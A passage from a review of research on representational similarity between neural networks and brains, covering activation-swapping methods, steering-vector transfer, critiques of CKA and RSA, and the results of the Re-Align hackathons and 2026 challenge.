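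The team found a similar pattern with large language models and DINOv2, a vision model, on Wikipedia images and captions. They reduced the information the images and captions shared by deleting characters from the text and replacing pixels with noise. At 5% corruption, alignment correlated strongly with the language models' performance, but at 25% the correlation was gone. This test is weaker than the one on artificial data, because deleting characters removes shared information without adding anything new to the text.

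Existing datasets provide a more natural comparison. For each one, the team trained transformers of different depths on each modality and correlated their alignment with their performance:

| Dataset | Task | Correlations between alignment and performance |
|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST | Identify a digit from an image and a recording | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| MUStARD | Detect sarcasm in TV shows | 0.01 to 0.53 |
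| URFUNNY | Detect humour in videos | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| MOSI | Judge sentiment in videos | −0.37 to 0.29 |
| MOSEI | Judge emotion in videos | −0.37 to −0.15 |

An image of a seven and the spoken word "seven" carry the same relevant information, while in the video tasks the words, voice and face each add something. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues suggest that engineers can use a positive correlation between alignment and performance to judge when deliberately aligning modalities would help. They may be right, but they did not increase the alignment of these networks and check whether performance improved, so depth could be raising both alignment and performance.

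*AlignVLM* (2025), probably the workshop paper by Ahmed Masry and colleagues, deliberately aligns a vision encoder with a language model to understand documents. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues point out that such methods would be unnecessary if useful alignment always emerged by itself. Documents may be a favourable case for alignment, because the image of a page and its text overlap so much.

### Swapping activity between networks

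A similarity score doesn't show whether a network uses the pattern the score detects. Two networks might arrange the same stimuli in the same way even if that arrangement affects only one network's output. In *Model Alignment Search* (2025), Satchel Grant (not the organiser Erin Grant) deals with this by moving activity from one network into another and observing what the second does.

Suppose that two networks have learned to count, and that one has seen five items and the other three. If the part of the first network's activity that encodes the count can stand in for the corresponding part in the second, the second should now behave as if it had seen five. The difficulty is finding the corresponding parts, because each network may spread the count over many units. The method therefore learns a rotation matrix Q for each network, which gathers the relevant information into a few coordinates.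 It then makes the swap:

h_new = Q_t⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_t h_t + D Q_s h_s]

h_s is the activity of the source network, and h_t is that of the target. The matrix D selects the coordinates to copy from the source, and I − D keeps the target's other coordinates. Multiplying by Q_t⁻¹ turns the result back into a form the target network can process. Training adjusts the rotations until the target behaves as the swap predicts. The final score is the share of correct responses on new examples, in whichever direction works worse.

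Satchel Grant first tried this on GRUs, networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state as they go. GRUs that differed only in their random starting point could exchange activity successfully, yet their input layers scored low on RSA. This was partly because the score used a rank correlation. With an ordinary correlation, it rose to near its maximum.

RSA and CKA made the opposite error when comparing GRUs with transformers, suggesting more similarity between their internal states than the swaps supported. A GRU stores the count in its state, so changing the state changes the count. The transformers recompute the count from the sequence at every step, so a swap at one step has little effect on later steps.

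A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence than a high score. It shows that the activity has the same function in both networks, at least for the behaviour tested. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because training may not have found the right rotations.

Model stitching, an older technique, learns a map from one network's activity to the other's and replaces the target's whole state. In Satchel Grant's tests, it worked almost perfectly even when the map could pass on only two dimensions, whereas the new method needed about four. However, a stitching map can draw on information that the source network contains but never uses, and it has to find only one workable state for each outcome. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than the new method's that the two networks encode the information alike.

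Satchel Grant acknowledges that the new method is not guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity from the swap. A swap may also put the target in a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with a related problem. Most of the tasks are also very simple. The one experiment on language models used small DeepSeek models fine-tuned to be toxic or harmless. Toxic models exchanged activity better with each other than with harmless ones, but harmless models did no better with each other than with toxic ones, so the method falls well short of a test for toxicity.

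Researchers can often record from brains but not intervene in them, so Satchel Grant developed a variant for brain comparisons that trains partly on recorded activity. In a simulation with two GRUs, one of which was treated as closed to intervention during training, the variant transferred activity to that network better than stitching did. With a real brain, researchers would still need some form of stimulation to confirm the result.

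Lee and colleagues provide a different kind of causal evidence by transferring steering vectors between models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's activity, makes a particular behaviour more likely. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the unembeddings of two models and used it to convert steering vectors from one to the other. For behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, vectors from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters mostly had effects on the 8-billion-parameter model similar to those of its own vectors. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic output in GPT2 in most cases.

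The transfer may depend largely on a shared arrangement of output words, so it doesn't show that the models reach their decisions in the same way. Adding a token's unembedding to a model's activity makes that token more likely, and the tokens closest to a steering vector often relate to the behaviour. One vector for short-sighted choices, for example, was close to "wait" when its sign was reversed.

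### Where the results agree and clash on universality

Lee and colleagues found that the larger Llama models match best at the output layer, while Klabunde and colleagues found that robust vision networks diverge there. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues compared how the models arrange tokens and did not check whether they predict the same next word. Klabunde and colleagues compared predictions, which can differ even when two networks have similar representations, because the networks can place the boundary between classes differently. Linhardt and colleagues' small language models similarly had human-like representations but gave poor answers.

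The papers disagree more seriously about architecture. Jones and colleagues claimed that robust networks converge regardless of architecture, and the ImageNet results partly support them. Satchel Grant found that a GRU and a transformer could learn the same task but end up with states that were not interchangeable. Both findings can be true, since two convolutional networks have far more in common than a GRU and a transformer do, but then "regardless of architecture" is too strong.

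The papers mostly agree that the task is important. Vielhaben's vision transformers have the same architecture but diverge in their later layers, as each specialises in what it was trained to do. Satchel Grant's GRUs also encode numbers differently when they learn different numerical tasks. But sharing a task isn't enough to make networks alike, since Klabunde's networks still differ in their predictions. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that networks have universal and non-universal parts, which fits these results better than calling networks wholly universal or wholly non-universal.

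The Platonic Representation Hypothesis could still hold despite many of these results, because it predicts convergence with scale and most of these networks are tiny by current standards. The limit that Tjandrasuwita and colleagues identified is harder to overcome by scaling. If a speaker's sarcasm is audible in the voice but can't be detected from the transcript, a model of any size that receives only the transcript can't represent it.

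## The hackathon and the dispute over how to measure similarity

In their 2025 call, the Re-Align Workshop's organisers justified the hackathon by pointing to "numerous debates" about similarity measures since the first edition and "little consensus" on which one works best. They hoped that practical work on a shared problem would give researchers a common language and make their results easier to reproduce. They cited four works from 2024 as examples of the debate.

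### Four objections to the usual measures

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested what a high similarity score guarantees. They took random noise and altered it step by step to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. They then checked whether a simple decoder could extract the same information from the altered noise as from the recordings, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. On one dataset, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the decoder still did worse on the noise than on the recordings. The team also found no general threshold for a good score. On another dataset, the score at which the noise contained most of the relevant information ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The team collected about 100 measures from 14 software packages,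 and CKA alone has at least 12 versions.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in their activity. The hard feature still mattered, because a small change to the activity could flip a network's answer about it without changing its answer about the easy one. A measure that gives more weight to features with more variance will therefore mostly compare the easy features. The order in which a network learned the features also affected its representations, so two networks that behave alike can get a low similarity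 score because they learned the features in different orders.

Meenakshi Khosla's objection is that RSA and CKA ignore what individual neurons respond to. If a researcher replaced each unit's activity with a mixture of several units' activity, in a way that preserved all the distances between stimuli, neither measure would change. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that the directions along which neurons encode stimuli are not arbitrary, because they were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures, and between networks and brains. This paper is probably a later version of the work that the organisers cited. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) had already proposed a stricter measure, which matches the units of one network with those of another even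 if the networks differ in size.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues criticised regression scores like Brain-Score's in an opinion piece, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* They argue that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, settled on predictive accuracy as a proxy, and then overfitted to it. In one case, the best-fitting models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit. They want researchers to use a wider range of methods, and do not propose a replacement score.

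Later results support their doubts about regression. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) changed the weights of the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard while keeping its function fixed. The model's score for inferotemporal cortex ranged from 0.618 to 0.719. Much of this range was specific to the images and recording sites used to steer the model, but a range of 0.039 remained on new ones. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested how well networks predict which of three objects people pick as the odd one out. Without any fitting to human data, six of the networks predicted between 39% and 54% of the choices. With a flexible linear transformation fitted to the human data, the same six predicted between 56% and 60%, which made them much harder to tell apart.

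A single new measure is unlikely to meet all these objections. Meeting Khosla's objection would require a stricter comparison of units, but Lampinen's suggests that even a strict comparison could mislead if it favours whatever a network represents most strongly.

### The format in Singapore

After Suresh and Cheung's tutorial, participants could join one of two sides. According to the instructions in the Re-Align Workshop's online repository, blue teams argued for universality and looked for the largest set of models with identical representations or behaviour. Red teams argued for idiosyncrasy and looked for images that separate models as much as possible. The pool contained more than 1,000 vision models. Blue teams submitted a list of models and red teams a list of images, each with a short explanation.

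The surviving instructions are undated, and the pool has about 1,300 models in another copy of the Re-Align Workshop's text, so some details may come from a revision made after April 2025.

These instructions did not specify which measure would decide the winner, or how similar two models had to be to count as identical. With a lenient enough threshold, a blue team could have put the whole pool in its set. Teams could also choose between comparing representations and comparing behaviour, although models can be similar in one and differ in the other, as in Linhardt and colleagues' work on small language models. This freedom suited an event meant to start a discussion, but it would have made the entries hard to compare.

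The organisers do not seem to have published any results from the hackathon. ICLR's *Hackathon Activity* (2025) has an empty abstract. In its 2026 call, the Re-Align Workshop described the hackathon as successful. It also promised "unexpected findings" from the event in the abstract on ICLR's page for the 2026 workshop, but gave none there. The slot in Singapore lasted at most an hour and a half, so the teams may have had time to do little more than try out the tools.

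### How the choice of images decides a score

Red teams could change only the images, but this can be enough to reduce an almost perfect similarity score to zero. For example, suppose two models with two units each are shown four images of dogs and four of cars. In both models, one unit encodes whether the image shows a dog or a car. Model A's other unit encodes whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, and model B's encodes whether the dog or car faces left or right.

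| Unit | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Dog 3 | Dog 4 | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category (both models) | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Setting (model A) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Direction (model B) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each row sums to zero, so centring changes nothing. The squares add up to 32 for the category unit and 8 for each of the others. The three rows are uncorrelated, so only the shared category unit contributes to the numerator of the CKA formula, which is 32² = 1,024. The denominator is the product of the two tables' norms, which are equal, and comes to 32² + 8² = 1,088. CKA is therefore 1,024/1,088 = 16/17, or about 0.94.

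Removing the cars leaves the category unit with the same value for every remaining image, so centring reduces it to zero. Only the setting and the direction remain, and they are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0 even though the models have not changed.

The result also depends on the measure, so a researcher could describe the two models as nearly identical or as only moderately similar. The category unit accounts for 80% of the variance in each model (32 out of 40), but CKA is 0.94 because it squares the variances, an effect that Cloos and colleagues derived mathematically. Normalized Bures similarity, a related measure that does not square them, is 0.80 for the same eight images, and the angular Procrustes score calculated from it is 0.59.

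Real networks show much the same division between what they share and what they don't. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down each of 162 models' similarity tables, covering 22,248 images, into 50 dimensions. They then measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. The more universal a dimension was, the more it depended on the object's category (a correlation of 0.63). In the most model-specific tenth of the dimensions, about 71% of the variance was within categories. These dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity table as the universal ones did.

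### The second hackathon and the debate at CCN

The organisers repeated the hackathon at CCN in August 2025 and described the two tasks more precisely. Cheung and colleagues asked blue teams to find or create large groups of different models that align closely, so twenty near-copies of one network no longer qualified. They asked red teams to find differences within groups of similar models that ought to align.

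The same conference had held a debate on universality the day before. *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (Fedorenko, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2025) set out a strong form of the view, that networks share with people exactly what they share with one another. If this is right, there is no point in comparing models to find the most brain-like one, which is the purpose of Brain-Score. Brian Cheung argued for the hypothesis, and Alex Williams, who had been on the closing panel in Singapore, argued against it.

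Mahner and colleagues' later results partly support Cheung's side. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted both the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex and people's similarity judgements. But this means that models differ in how well they match brains and people, so there is still reason to compare them.

### The 2026 challenge

For the 2026 workshop, the organisers turned the hackathon into a competition with a leaderboard and a fixed measure of similarity. Under the rules in Re-Align Workshop's *The Re-Align Hackathon* (2026), a blue team picked the 20 most closely aligned models from a list of 141. A red team picked 1,000 images on which the models' representations diverged as much as possible. The images came from ImageNet or from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in cluttered scenes. Teams could use any measure to choose,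 but only CKA counted towards the score, and the organisers calculated it on a hidden set of images for the blue teams.

The organizers received seven submissions, with 81 attempts on the blue side and 90 on the red, according to the Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports*. They accepted five reports and highlighted one from each side. The same researchers wrote both highlighted reports and presented them together in *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026).

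Their red entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, works like the example with dogs and cars. All the models can classify ImageNet's pictures, so they agree on the broad categories, and images from many categories raise CKA. The team therefore used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives. They ran 6,250 of these through 25 models and used an algorithm to swap pictures in and out to find the 1,000 with the lowest average CKA. The entry came first with a score of 0.5544. The score is one minus the average CKA, so CKA had fallen to about 0.45.

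*Dogs aren't Cars* claims that restricting the images in this way removes the categorical signal "entirely". This is an overstatement, because the pictures cover 118 breeds and seven wild canids, all separate classes in ImageNet, so the models may still agree about breeds. It is also unclear how much the restriction contributed to the score, because the paper does not report the same algorithm's score on pictures from many categories. A rival entry, *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* (2026), scored 0.5447 with 700 images from ObjectNet and 300 from ImageNet. That team looked for images that the models represent very differently from one another, and avoided picking many that caused the same kind of disagreement. Using only dogs is evidently a good way to lower CKA, but the rival team did almost as well without it.

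The winners' blue entry, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, had to search among nearly 10²⁴ possible sets of 20 models. The team calculated CKA for pairs of models on its own images, then used several search algorithms to find the most closely aligned group. Based on earlier papers, the team expected this group to consist of vision transformers, but most of the models were lightweight convolutional networks. A competing report, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, gives scores for other kinds of sets.

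| Set of 20 models | Average CKA in the competition |
|---|---|
| Mostly lightweight convolutional networks (winner) | 0.759 |
| Larger convolutional networks (same team) | 0.736 |
| Convolutional networks, many with built-in blurring, and some hybrids (rival team) | 0.729 |
| Vision transformers (rival team) | 0.70 |
| Mixture of convolutional networks and transformers (rival team) | 0.68 |
| Baseline | 0.556 |

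The winners suggest that limited capacity forces small networks into similar solutions, while larger networks have room to diverge. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They say that small networks beat transformers "by a wide margin", but they never submitted their own set of transformers, which had scored only 0.49 and 0.39 on their test images. The rival team's transformers reached 0.70 in the competition, so the real margin may be much smaller. Also, not all the winning networks are small. VGG-11 has about 133 million parameters, more than many vision transformers. A better test would compare small and large versions of the same design.

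The rival team also found that a blue score depends heavily on the images. Their mixed set had an average CKA of 0.96 on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, 0.75 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, and 0.68 on the organisers' hidden images. The mixed set beat the team's best entry on Imagenette, where that entry scored 0.86, but lost to it in the competition. The team's own estimates are noisy because they used only 500 images from each collection, but a fall from 0.96 to 0.68 is large.

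### What the leaderboard could not settle

In 2026, fixing the similarity measure made the entries comparable, and testing on hidden images revealed sets of models that aligned well only on the images a team had used to choose them. The surviving 2025 instructions are looser and include neither a fixed measure nor hidden images. They called for a brief explanation of each entry, while the 2026 teams had to submit a report on how they chose their models or images, which makes it easier for other researchers to check why an entry scored well.

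A competition scored only with CKA can't show whether CKA is the right measure. The organisers invited reports that proposed new measures, but the accepted ones all described attempts to raise or lower CKA. None of the teams reported whether the 20 winning networks would also come first on another measure, such as Procrustes or the overlap between nearest neighbours. This would be worth checking because Klabunde and colleagues found that networks can appear to converge on one similarity measure but not on another.

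People who compete on a score learn how to influence it. Schaeffer and colleagues see this weakness in regression scores, and the contest had it too. The red winners openly described category structure as "a vulnerability to exploit" and recommended that researchers who want to measure "genuine" alignment use images from a single category.

This is good advice for someone who wants to know whether two models distinguish individual dogs in the same way, but agreement on categories is more than a distortion. Grouping dogs together and apart from cars is part of how a system represents the world. The dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found to be universal are largely about categories, and they predict the activity of monkeys' neurons and people's judgements well. Leaving them out would remove much of what models have in common with brains. Reporting one score across categories and another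 within them would be more informative, though both would still depend on which categories the researcher picks.

Another option is to compare representations one image at a time, which would show where two models agree instead of averaging over all images. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) proposes a method for this. It responds to a gap the organisers identified in 2025. Researchers still have no principled way to distinguish what is universal across models from what is peculiar to individual ones.
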